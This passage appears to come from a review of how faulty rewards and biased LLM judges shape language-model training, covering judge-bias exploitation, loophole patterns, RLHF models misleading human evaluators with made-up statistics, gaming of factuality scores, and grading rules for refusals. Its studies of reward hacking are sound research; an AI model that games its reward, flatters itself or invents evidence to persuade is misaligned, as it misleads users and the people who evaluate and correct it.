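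Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, the average policy gradient is (1 − 2p) times the correct one, so at 20% it keeps the same direction and 60% of its strength. Errors affecting individual answers did more harm. With 10% of answers affected, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with LLM judges that predicted whether each program would pass. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. The smaller judge's errors may have followed a pattern the policy could learn, but each result comes from a single run, and the judges also differed in accuracy.

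Clearer evidence comes from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), which compares random errors by the checker with errors that depend on what the answer contains. Moderate random errors slowed training but had little effect on the final result. When the checker accepted any number close to the right one, it soon accepted nearly every wrong answer, and progress stalled. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers* that when the checker accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", the share of correct answers ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

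Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find and repeat the error. They add that random errors can also do harm: one Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong, while a Qwen model of similar size tolerated 40%. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Summaries, unlike math answers, can rarely be scored as simply right or wrong, but a policy can repeat an error just as easily in either case.

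### Training with a known bias

As an equation, the model of a judge's score that Wang and colleagues use is

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

where J is the score for answer y to prompt x, B is the bias and ε is the noise. Over many answers the noise tends to cancel out, while the bias keeps pushing the policy in the same direction.

Wang and colleagues added a bias to the reward themselves so that they could observe it. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 to the reward if the answer had a particular feature. The features were specific words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a set format. They trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO on either health questions or instruction-following tasks, and used 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 models for both judges.

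The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations of feature and task. In these runs, the total reward kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell. The table shows when this began. The odds ratio comes from the first 60 steps, and a value above 1 means the feature was more common in answers that succeeded at the task than in those that failed.

| Feature with a bonus | Task | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
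|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Specific words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Specific words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Set format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, the policy exploited a feature sooner if that feature tended to appear in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the task reinforces such features along with the good answers. If so, a policy might learn to invent details fairly early, because good answers also tend to be detailed, but none of the runs tested this.

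Training on the biased rewards also affected performance on separate benchmarks. The starting model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. Training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4, training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1, and training with a bonus for either of the other two features that the policy exploited raised it by less than two points. On a test of instruction following, all three policies that exploited a bonus scored below the starting model.

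Scores on Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM to compare answers, did not always reflect the damage. The self-praising policy trained on instructions scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's own judge favored the exploited habits.

Exploitation was also detectable in the training logs. In five of the six runs, an LLM agent placed the start of exploitation within 16 steps of the reference. It saw the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the bonus. But invented details are harder to spot than repeated self-praise, because they differ from answer to answer and can only be recognised by checking them.

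These experiments show that a small model can learn to exploit a consistent bias in ways that lower quality, but they don't measure how large such biases are in ordinary judges. A bonus of 0.5 is large, given that a rubric score above 0.5 counted as success. However, features with lower odds ratios still took longer to exploit when Wang and colleagues changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1. The rubric judge also has its own biases, so its score is only a proxy for true quality.

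### Predicting which weakness a policy will exploit

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict before training which of a judge's existing weaknesses a policy would exploit. They based the prediction on each pattern's exposure, which is how often the starting policy produces it multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. In their runs, the policy wrote 256 answers per step. If 2% of these followed a pattern that the judge wrongly accepted 60% of the time, the pattern would earn about three undeserved rewards per step.

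The task was to solve maths problems, and the judge compared each answer with the correct one. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns that contain no mathematics, such as a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:", or a bare claim that the answer is correct. The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced these patterns on its own only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so the researchers fine-tuned it on examples that included each pattern at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%. They then trained it with GRPO for 300 steps.

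The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was the one the judge accepted most often in only six of these runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only two. In six further runs with two patterns in the fine-tuning data, exposure again correctly predicted the exploited pattern every time.

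A judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. One judge had a balanced accuracy of 97.9% on the policy's own answers, yet the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model that judge was developed from was less accurate, at 93.3%, but the policy exploited it in only one of three runs.

When Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one pattern banned, the prediction was right in three. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall, so the pattern had almost no advantage under GRPO. Exposure also predicts only the first pattern, and in several runs another pattern that the judge accepted more often later became dominant.

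Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, even though some patterns had high exposure on easy ones. Most honest attempts at a hard problem fail, so an accepted trick may be the only answer in its group that earns a reward. GRPO then gives it an advantage about 2.6 times as large as it would get on an easy problem.

Unlike these patterns, unsupported claims are already common in model outputs. Ramnath and colleagues found at least one hallucination in 70% of the dialogue summaries they checked. Training could therefore reinforce such claims without any fine-tuning to make them common first, but they would also have to score better than the faithful answers in the same group. The results on hard problems suggest that this is most likely when the policy can't write a good faithful answer, for instance because the source contains little information or the policy hasn't learned the facts.

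That extension is untested. All the evidence comes from one small policy trained on maths problems without a KL penalty, and the policy exploited nothing in the three main runs without added patterns. The method also requires a list of possible weaknesses in advance, which is harder to draw up for invented details than for lone braces.

### Training on human approval

Researchers studied the same problem with human evaluators before LLM judges became common in training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The question-answering model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a reward model trained either on people's evaluations of similar arguments or on general chat preferences. The programming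 model earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests, a stand-in for the quick checks people tend to make.

People then judged the answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. Their approval rate was 6 to 14 percentage points higher for the answers from after training, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers.

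| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model for chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models invented evidence both before and after training, but the evaluators found it more convincing after training. In one case, a model supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

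Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and challenged these results in their ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward models never saw the passage and so could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. The policy saw only the beginning of the passage, which in about 86% to 88% of cases lacked enough information to answer the question. In those cases, it could do little except guess and argue well.

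They reran the version with the chat-preference reward model. This time they gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, used a newer policy and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. When they cut the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy learned so little, but the decline in accuracy seems to have also depended on the older model or the original prompt.

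The rerun covers one of the three settings, and nobody repeated the human evaluation. Still, the criticism greatly weakens the study as evidence about normal RLHF, where developers would try to give both models the text they need. The original result remains relevant to judges that aren't given the source. Such a judge can almost never detect an invented quotation from the passage, so the quotation raises the reward whenever it makes the answer more convincing.

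## What happened to models trained on preference scores

Wang and colleagues planted the biases that their policies exploited. An ordinary preference judge may not favour invented details strongly enough to change how a policy writes. Researchers can test this by training copies of one model on different rewards and counting the unsupported claims each copy makes.

### A quality score and two factual rewards

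Chen and colleagues ran this comparison in October 2025 on two Qwen3 reasoning models, one with eight billion parameters and one with four billion. They collected real user requests that call for factual answers, saved up to ten relevant web pages for each request, and used GRPO to train copies of both models on three rewards.

One reward was an LLM judge's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. Another was the VeriScore claim score, the share of an answer's checkable claims that the saved pages supported. The third, the binary retrieval-augmented reward, used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to compare the whole answer with the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages. The answer earned 0 if the passages contradicted anything in it and 1 otherwise.

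A biography with nine correct claims and one wrong date could therefore get a claim score of 0.9 but a binary reward of 0, provided one of the passages gave the right date. A claim that the passages don't mention lowers the claim score but doesn't affect the binary reward.

The table shows the share of wrong claims in long answers, which were biographies and descriptions of other, often obscure, subjects. It also shows the share of wrong answers to short questions about general facts and graduate-level science, where the models could reply "I don't know". AlpacaEval tests general helpfulness by having an LLM compare answers in pairs. Its score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins, adjusted for length.

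| Model and reward | Wrong claims, long answers | Wrong answers, short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Claim score | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 |
| Quality judge | 68.1% | 67.2% | 42.3 |
| Claim score | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 |
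| Binary reward | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 |

Training on the quality judge made long answers slightly less accurate and short ones slightly more accurate. Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs or confidence intervals, so a second run might give different figures. The direction was consistent, though. For both models, the share of wrong claims rose by 0.7 to 4.2 percentage points on both sets of long answers, and the share of wrong answers fell on both sets of short questions.

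One explanation is that a short answer has no room for added detail, so a judge that rewards detail can't encourage the model to invent any. Chen and colleagues give an example of such a judge, which raised a detailed answer's score by only 0.1 when they corrected a factual error in it. In a GRPO group like the four council summaries, a difference of 0.1 changes the advantage by 0.14, while a one-point preference for a fuller answer changes it by 1.4. A single example can't show how the judge usually scores errors, but this one is consistent with the rise in wrong claims.

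The quality judge also barely improved general helpfulness, raising the AlpacaEval score by less than one point for either model. The smaller model's score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 86.1 to 74.3. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when training greatly raises the scores that judges give a model.

Both factual rewards reduced errors much more than the quality judge increased them. But the claim score also lowered the larger model's AlpacaEval score by more than 12 points. Chen and colleagues found that models could raise their claim score by adding true but irrelevant statements, or by replacing specific details with general remarks that are almost always true. AlpacaEval's judge may overrate detail, but the binary reward also led to shorter answers and hardly changed the AlpacaEval score.

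In biographies, the larger model made an average of 30.0 claims before training on the binary reward and 13.6 after. The number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the reduction was in wrong or unsupported claims.

Chen and colleagues also tried several variations of the factual rewards. Turning the claim score into a pass or fail at 50% still made answers less helpful. When the reward was the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict, the policy wrote correct but less relevant statements. When the model that had given the binary verdicts instead rated factuality from 0 to 10, the policy exploited that model's preference for certain styles of answer. Style can evidently affect a judge's graded score even when the judge has the evidence and is told to consider only accuracy.

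Training without reinforcement learning had a weaker effect. Using the claim score to choose pairs for DPO reduced the larger model's share of wrong claims in long answers from 61.9% to 53.4%. Training the model to imitate its own best-scoring answers reduced the share only to 60.9%. Chen and colleagues suggest that answers collected once, before training, still contain errors that the model then learns.

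### Why the binary reward depends on a KL penalty

The binary reward is 1 for both a correct answer and "I don't know", because a refusal doesn't contradict anything. A policy that refused every question would therefore get the maximum reward, but the KL penalty discourages this.

Under the earlier formula for the best possible policy, correct answers and refusals become more likely by the same factor because they earn the same reward. Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, answers wrongly 38% of the time, and refuses 2% of the time. If training removes the wrong answers, the ratio of correct answers to refusals stays at 60 to 2, so the model answers correctly about 97% of the time. If the model only ever answers a question wrongly or refuses, the same process leaves only refusals.

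In practice, learning to refuse one question may make the model refuse others that it could have answered. The penalty discourages these extra refusals.

The larger model came fairly close to the ideal. The table shows its results, calculated from the published rates, on PopQA (questions about more and less popular subjects) and GPQA (the science questions).

| Result | PopQA before | PopQA after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
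|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.4% | 18.0% | 48.8% | 44.2% |
| Wrong | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| Declined | 8.4% | 55.2% | 1.2% | 27.5% |

The extra refusals on PopQA removed only about an eighth of the model's correct answers. Random refusals would have removed about half, so the model had learned to recognise many of the questions it would get wrong. It could still produce the correct answers after training. When the instructions required an answer to every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training.

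The strength of the penalty matters greatly. One model earned its rewards by writing very short, uninformative answers when the coefficient was 0.001, but its answers stayed informative at 0.003. That model was presumably the four-billion-parameter one, because the larger model used 0.001 in the main experiment without this problem. A developer would have to find a suitable value for each model.

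### Training on writing preferences alone

In HARPO, the October 2026 study, Yu, Jiang and colleagues tested a preference reward that changed the model much more. They trained Qwen3-4B on 3,000 creative-writing prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The reward model was HA-GRM, their hallucination checker, which they had also trained to judge writing. It compared each output with a reference answer on qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and novelty.

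After training, the model summarised 831 documents from Vectara's leaderboard and answered 2,556 questions from supplied articles. HA-GRM then judged whether each output contained a hallucination, so each rate is the share of outputs it flagged. The table also includes three other versions of the training. For the two scores on the right, an LLM judge rated responses to Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts and its difficult general prompts.

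| Training of Qwen3-4B | Hallucinated summaries | Hallucinated answers | Creative writing | General prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 (7.3%) | 84 (3.3%) | 17.0 | 11.2 |
| Writing reward only | 202 (24.3%) | 68 (2.7%) | 43.4 | 11.5 |
| Hallucination reward only | 6 (0.7%) | 25 (1.0%) | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| Average of both rewards | 31 (3.7%) | 23 (0.9%) | 28.8 | 5.6 |
| Full HARPO method | 9 (1.1%) | 26 (1.0%) | 27.5 | 12.4 |

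The writing reward more than doubled the creative-writing score and more than tripled the number of hallucinated summaries, from 61 to 202. That increase is too large to come from the choice of documents, but Yu, Jiang and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so another training run might have produced a smaller or larger increase. The number of hallucinated answers to questions fell slightly, as it did for short questions in the study by Chen and colleagues, but the fall of 16 answers out of 2,556 could be chance.

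However, the training prompts were for creative writing, where inventing things is often the task, so the increase does not mean that a judge of summaries would reward hallucination. The model may have learned to embellish stories and then done the same to news. The result shows that a habit rewarded in one kind of writing can spread to another, which matters to developers who train one model for many purposes. If the judge had scored summaries with access to the source, the increase might have been much smaller.

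Length could also account for some of the increase. Under the writing reward, summaries grew steadily longer during training, and a longer summary has more sentences that could contain a hallucination. But if the chance of a hallucination per sentence had stayed the same, summaries would have had to be more than three times as long to raise the rate from 7.3% to 24.3%.

HA-GRM's errors are another possible cause. It wrongly flagged about 4% of faithful summaries in RAGTruth. That is too few to explain a rate of 24.3%, but it may wrongly flag more when the writing is colourful. No human checked the summaries, so the true size of the increase is uncertain.

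### Averaging two rewards or using a gate

HARPO's remedy is to withhold the writing reward from any output in which HA-GRM finds a hallucination. Yu, Jiang and colleagues define the hallucination reward as 1 if the checker marks nothing. Otherwise it is negative, and equals the share of the text that the checker marks. The full reward is

$$R = R_{\text{hallucination}} + g \cdot R_{\text{writing}}$$

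where g is 1 if the checker finds no hallucination and 0 if it finds one. The alternative they tested scales the writing reward to lie between 0 and 1 and takes the average of the two.

In the council example, "until spring" and "citing rising costs" make up a third of Summary B's characters. If the checker marks both phrases, B's hallucination reward is about −0.33, and Summary A's is 1. If the writing rewards are 0.9 for the livelier B and 0.4 for A, averaging gives A 0.70 and B 0.28, while the gate gives A 1.40 and B −0.33, so A wins under both methods. Averaging can never rank a marked output above an unmarked one, because their hallucination rewards always differ by more than 1 and their writing rewards differ by at most 1.

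The two methods can rank outputs differently when every output in the group contains a detected hallucination. Suppose a dull third summary has a writing reward of 0.2, and the checker marks a quarter of it as hallucinated. Averaging gives it about −0.03, below B's 0.28. The gate excludes the writing reward, so the dull summary scores higher, at −0.25 against B's −0.33. Averaging can therefore reward the most attractive unfaithful answer when a policy can't yet write a faithful one.

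The gate does nothing about errors the checker misses. If the checker missed both inventions in B, B would get 1.9 and A only 1.4. Such misses would be common, since HA-GRM missed about two in five of the hallucinated summaries in RAGTruth. The penalty also depends on the share of the text that the checker marks, so adding harmless words to an output with a detected hallucination reduces it.

The full method produced fewer hallucinated summaries than averaging (9 against 31) and did much better on general prompts. Averaging did slightly better on creative writing and questions. But the full method also changed the order of the training data, starting with 95% creative-writing prompts and gradually moving to 95% summaries and questions.

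The order seems to have mattered at least as much as the gate. With the same gate and a constant mixture of prompts, 4.1% of summaries were hallucinated, about the same as with averaging. If the averaged run also used a constant mixture, the gate by itself made little difference to summaries. When the order was reversed, so that training ended on creative writing, the rate was 9.6%, higher than before training despite the gate.

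The full method lowered both hallucination rates and raised both writing scores in all five models that Yu, Jiang and colleagues tested, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. A preference reward can evidently be combined with a hallucination check without obviously worsening writing quality or increasing hallucinations. The size of the improvement is less certain because HA-GRM both supplied the reward and graded the results. A policy trained to avoid HA-GRM's flags may have learned to write hallucinations that HA-GRM misses. This objection applies less to the run that used only the writing reward, since that run did not reward the policy for avoiding flags.

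### When people check the summaries

Human checks avoid this problem, and the earliest well-known result favours preference training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT by training it first on answers people had written and then with a reward model of people's preferences. On tasks such as summarising, where the output should contain only information from the input, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

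The preferences came from humans, and the comparison covers training on written examples as well as on preferences. GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, so the written examples may account for much of the difference by showing it what a summary is. Still, the result shows that a model trained on preferences need not invent more than the model it came from.

Developers then used LLMs instead of people to compare answers. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained Google's smallest PaLM 2 model to summarise Reddit posts, using preferences from either people or the largest PaLM 2. The AI judge read the post and both summaries, and considered coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality before choosing. Human evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on AI preferences to those from the starting model 71% of the time. The new summaries were longer, averaging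 164 characters against 132, and adjusting for length reduced the figure to 59%. Evaluators liked summaries from the model trained on human preferences equally well.

Lee and colleagues noticed that the model trained on human preferences sometimes hallucinated when the model trained on AI preferences did not. One of its summaries gave the writer's age as 20, which the post neither stated nor implied. But the researchers found no significant difference when annotators ranked both models' summaries of 70 posts for accuracy, coverage and coherence, without knowing which model had written which. The study gives no reason to think that training on AI preferences leads to more hallucination than training on human ones. It also doesn't show whether either kind of training increased hallucination, because the 70-post check left out the model as it was before preference training.

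Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) made the comparison missing there in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*. They collected 13 models' summaries of articles, reports, meetings and other texts, and had LLMs score them in four ways. They turned each set of scores into 92,000 pairs of better and worse summaries, then used DPO to train a separate Llama 3 8B model on each set of pairs. Crowd workers checked every sentence in 70 summaries from each model against the source. The table shows the share of sentences they found unfaithful and the share of a document's key facts that the summary covered (completeness).

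| Feedback used in training | Unfaithful sentences | Key facts covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8% | 63.6% |
| One overall score from Llama 3 8B | 13.2% | 66.9% |
| One overall score from Llama 3 70B | 5.3% | 67.5% |
| Three separate scores from Llama 3 70B | 7.5% | 66.4% |
| Sentence and key-fact checks by Llama 3 70B | 2.0% | 69.7% |

Training on an overall quality score made the summaries less faithful when the score came from the small judge and more faithful when it came from the larger judge. Asking for a single preference score is therefore not enough to cause hallucination. The larger judge's overall scores also matched human ratings of summaries more closely, with a correlation of 0.47 compared with 0.36 for the small judge.

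With 70 summaries per model, the rise from 9.8% to 13.2% could be chance, but an automatic evaluation on 1,400 documents found a similar rise, from 13.6% to 16.4%. The automatic evaluation and the crowd workers disagreed about whether three separate scores were better for faithfulness than one overall score, so that difference probably means little. Both evaluations clearly favoured the detailed checks, in which the judge decided whether each sentence was faithful and which key facts the summary included. The training score was the average of faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, so it was still a kind of preference score, but any invented sentence the judge detected was sure to lower it.

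These results are the most direct evidence on summaries, because people checked the summaries and the judge had the source. They suggest that a weak judge may do some harm and a better one can help. But Llama 3 70B is itself old by late-2026 standards, and the policy was small. Song and colleagues also used DPO on pairs collected in advance, so the policy could not search for answers that the judge wrongly rewards, as it could with GRPO.

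### The pairs and the training method

The scores also determined which summary in each training pair was rejected. Three of the 13 summarisers predate today's LLMs. When the judges gave scores from 1 to 5, 61% to 81% of the rejected summaries came from these older systems, and the chosen ones nearly always came from LLMs. Many pairs therefore taught the policy to write like an LLM, which it already did. With the detailed checks, only 31% of the rejected summaries came from the older systems, so the pairs contained more information about what separates a good LLM summary from a bad one.

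*TrueBrief* (2026), a study of small summarising models, also found that results depend heavily on the preference pairs. DPO produced the most faithful summaries when the rejected summaries included both contradictions of the source and additions to it. Inserting far more hallucinations made the results worse. One possible reason is that a summary full of mistakes is easy to tell from a good one, so the model learns little about avoiding a single invented date in an otherwise accurate text.

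Another way to get closely matched pairs is to correct a summary and keep both versions. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), the model revises its own summary of a hospital stay using the output of a hallucination detector, and DPO training uses the revision as the preferred version. The two versions should differ less in style than summaries written by different models, though a revision can introduce new errors or remove useful details.

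Even good feedback can fail to improve a model if the training method uses it poorly. Song and colleagues trained a reward model on their detailed scores, then used it to train the policy with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method. According to the automatic evaluation, the share of unfaithful sentences rose from 13.6% to 15.8%, whereas DPO on the same feedback had lowered it to 6.9%. They suspect that the reward model, built from the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, could not reproduce the scores accurately. KTO, which learns from summaries individually labelled good or bad, raised the share of unfaithful sentences to 19.1% but made the summaries much more concise.

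The effect of training also depends on what the feedback rewards. When Song and colleagues chose the pairs by completeness alone, the policy covered more key facts, but its share of unfaithful sentences rose from 13.6% to 15.4%. Choosing by faithfulness alone lowered the share to 5.8% and left completeness almost unchanged. These figures again come from the automatic evaluation. The increase under completeness is small, but one would expect it if the policy included more than it could state accurately.

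### Longer answers and unfamiliar facts

A model that answers from memory has no source to draw on when a judge rewards more detail. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied this in *FLAME* with Llama 2 70B. They first fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written answers. The model then wrote several answers to each of about 20,000 further prompts and judged the quality of its own answers. Finally, they trained it with DPO on pairs of better and worse answers.

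An LLM judge preferred the new model's answers to the previous version's 73% of the time. The new answers were also longer, and the average biography grew from 1,221 to 1,494 characters. The table shows how FActScore changed on three sets of factual prompts.

| Prompts | Correct claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer | Share of claims that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 21.1 → 24.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 | 44.7% → 42.3% |
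| Factual prompts from AlpacaEval | 16.7 → 22.9 | 29.0 → 34.6 | 38.6% → 41.6% |
| FAVA, a set of knowledge questions | 21.2 → 28.1 | 25.8 → 26.8 | 54.4% → 52.9% |

The number of wrong claims per answer rose on all three, but the share of claims that were correct fell on two and rose on one. Whether training increased hallucination therefore depends on which measure is used. After training, a biography contained about eight more false or unsupported statements and three or four more correct ones, but the share of its statements that were correct changed very little.

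When Lin and colleagues added training pairs chosen for factual accuracy, the number of wrong claims in biographies fell from 35.0 to 30.3, and the LLM judge rated the answers about as good as before. Training on only the accuracy pairs reduced the number to 23.9, but the judge then preferred the new answers to those from ordinary preference training only 41% of the time.

Lin and colleagues also found that training a model to prefer more accurate answers can make it less accurate. In a smaller experiment, they had Llama 2 7B write biographies with and without the ability to look up documents. About 55% of the claims were correct with documents and 39% without. They then trained the model to prefer the biographies written with documents. Afterwards, when it wrote from memory, only 23.5% of its claims were correct, and it made about 35 wrong claims per biography. When they instead trained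 it to prefer the more accurate of its own answers from memory, 41.6% of its claims were correct.

Lin and colleagues argue that this happened because the biographies written with documents contained facts the model had never learned, so it could copy their specific style but not their content. Even a perfectly accurate judge could have this effect if it always chose answers from a better-informed model. Summarisation is less prone to the problem because the source contains the facts, whichever model wrote the preferred summary. This may partly explain why Song and colleagues' summarisers became more faithful even though they learned from other models' outputs.

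## How grading treats guesses, hedges and refusals

A model that lacks a fact can guess, guess with a hedge, or refuse to answer. Which of these it learns to do depends partly on how the grader scores a refusal compared with a wrong guess. Most of the evidence comes from short questions with a single correct answer, which a grader can easily check.

### Answering too often and sounding too sure

"Confident hallucination" can mean that a model answered when it should have refused, or that it stated a wrong answer with too much certainty. Suppose two models each get 100 questions about birthdays. One answers all of them with a stated confidence of about 40% and gets 40 right, so its confidence is accurate even though it gives 60 wrong answers. The other answers only 30, with a stated confidence of 100%, and gets 24 right, so it gives only six wrong answers but overstates its accuracy by 20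 percentage points.

Error and abstention rates show the first model's fault, while calibration shows the second's. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, so a calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence.

A model can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell which questions to refuse. The first model is perfectly calibrated, but it has the same confidence in every answer, so it can't separate its 40 right answers from its 60 wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call this ability "discrimination". It is commonly measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones. In the studies they reviewed, it mostly fell between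 0.70 and 0.85 for factual questions.

One simulation used a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. Refusing enough of its lowest-confidence questions to reduce the error rate to 5% would also lose 52% of its correct answers. That loss would be about 28% with an AUROC of 0.85, and would fall below 5% only with an AUROC of about 0.95.

Because refusing has such serious drawbacks, Yona and colleagues want models to answer and indicate any uncertainty. They would count only confident errors as hallucinations, and they want each hedge to reflect how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. Such hedges would not help with errors that a model makes consistently, because its answers would not conflict.

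### Why guessing pays

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for both errors and refusals. If a model has probability q of being right, it scores q points on average by guessing and 0 by refusing. Guessing therefore scores higher whenever q is above zero, even when the model is asked for someone's birthday and picks a date at random.

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and a refusal still earns 0, the average score for answering is

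$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

Answering gains points on average only when q, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. For t = 0.75, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and a refusal scores 0. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average by answering. With a 60% chance, its average score would be 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so it should refuse. At exactly 75%, answering and refusing are equally good. Giving 0.75 points for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

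OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that AI developers should deduct points for wrong answers, as some school exams have long done, because most benchmarks reward guessing. It compares two OpenAI models on the factual questions of SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly and refused 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and refused 52%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better. If a correct answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0 and an error −3, o4-mini would average about −2.0 points per question and gpt-5-thinking-mini about −0.6. Both would score below a model that refused every question, which would average 0.

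*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested how such grading affects the case for a simple safeguard, in which a model answers each question twice and refuses if its two answers disagree. The table shows results on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, calculated from the published scores and accurate to about a percentage point.

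| Model | Correct → with safeguard | Wrong → with safeguard | Refused → with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The safeguard removed more wrong answers than right ones for every model, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, including the score for a refusal, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty tested.

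Even without any safeguard, the models refused more often when the rule was stated, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four had negative average scores, so they would have done better by refusing every question. The experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage a useful safeguard. Because it involved no training, it doesn't show how much those scores contribute to hallucination in the first place.

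### Whether incentives are the cause

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the view that incentives explain hallucination. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's LLMs, continues text by following statistical patterns and can't detect that it lacks a fact. On this view, better grading could change the style of its answers but not remove the cause of hallucination. Their evidence comes from their own experiments with an external checker, which compares claims with a structured database and forces the model to refuse when a claim fails the check. They report that it prevented all false answers.

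Kalai and colleagues also trace hallucinations to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, they prove that a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training examples containing a fact that appears only once in the data. They use grading to explain why later training doesn't remove these errors.

The claim that a transformer can't learn when to refuse is harder to defend. With the binary retrieval reward, Chen and colleagues' larger model learned to refuse mostly questions it would have got wrong, so it must have had some information about its likely errors. The success of an external checker shows that outside evidence helps, but not that it is necessary. Yona and colleagues describe a more serious limit, which is that a model's information about its own errors may be too weak to remove most of them without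 also refusing many questions it would have got right.

### Training with a penalty for wrong answers

*TruthRL* (2025) compares two rewards for training with GRPO. Under a binary reward, which gives refusals and errors the same score, the policy soon hardly ever refused. A three-way reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for an error kept refusals at a meaningful level. By the formula above, a penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

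GRPO compares answers within each group, which helps explain the difference. If a group contains only refusals and wrong answers, the binary reward gives them all the same score and the policy learns nothing, whereas the three-way reward makes the refusals more likely. If the group contains correct answers and refusals, the three-way reward makes the refusals less likely, which trains the policy to keep answering the questions it can get right.

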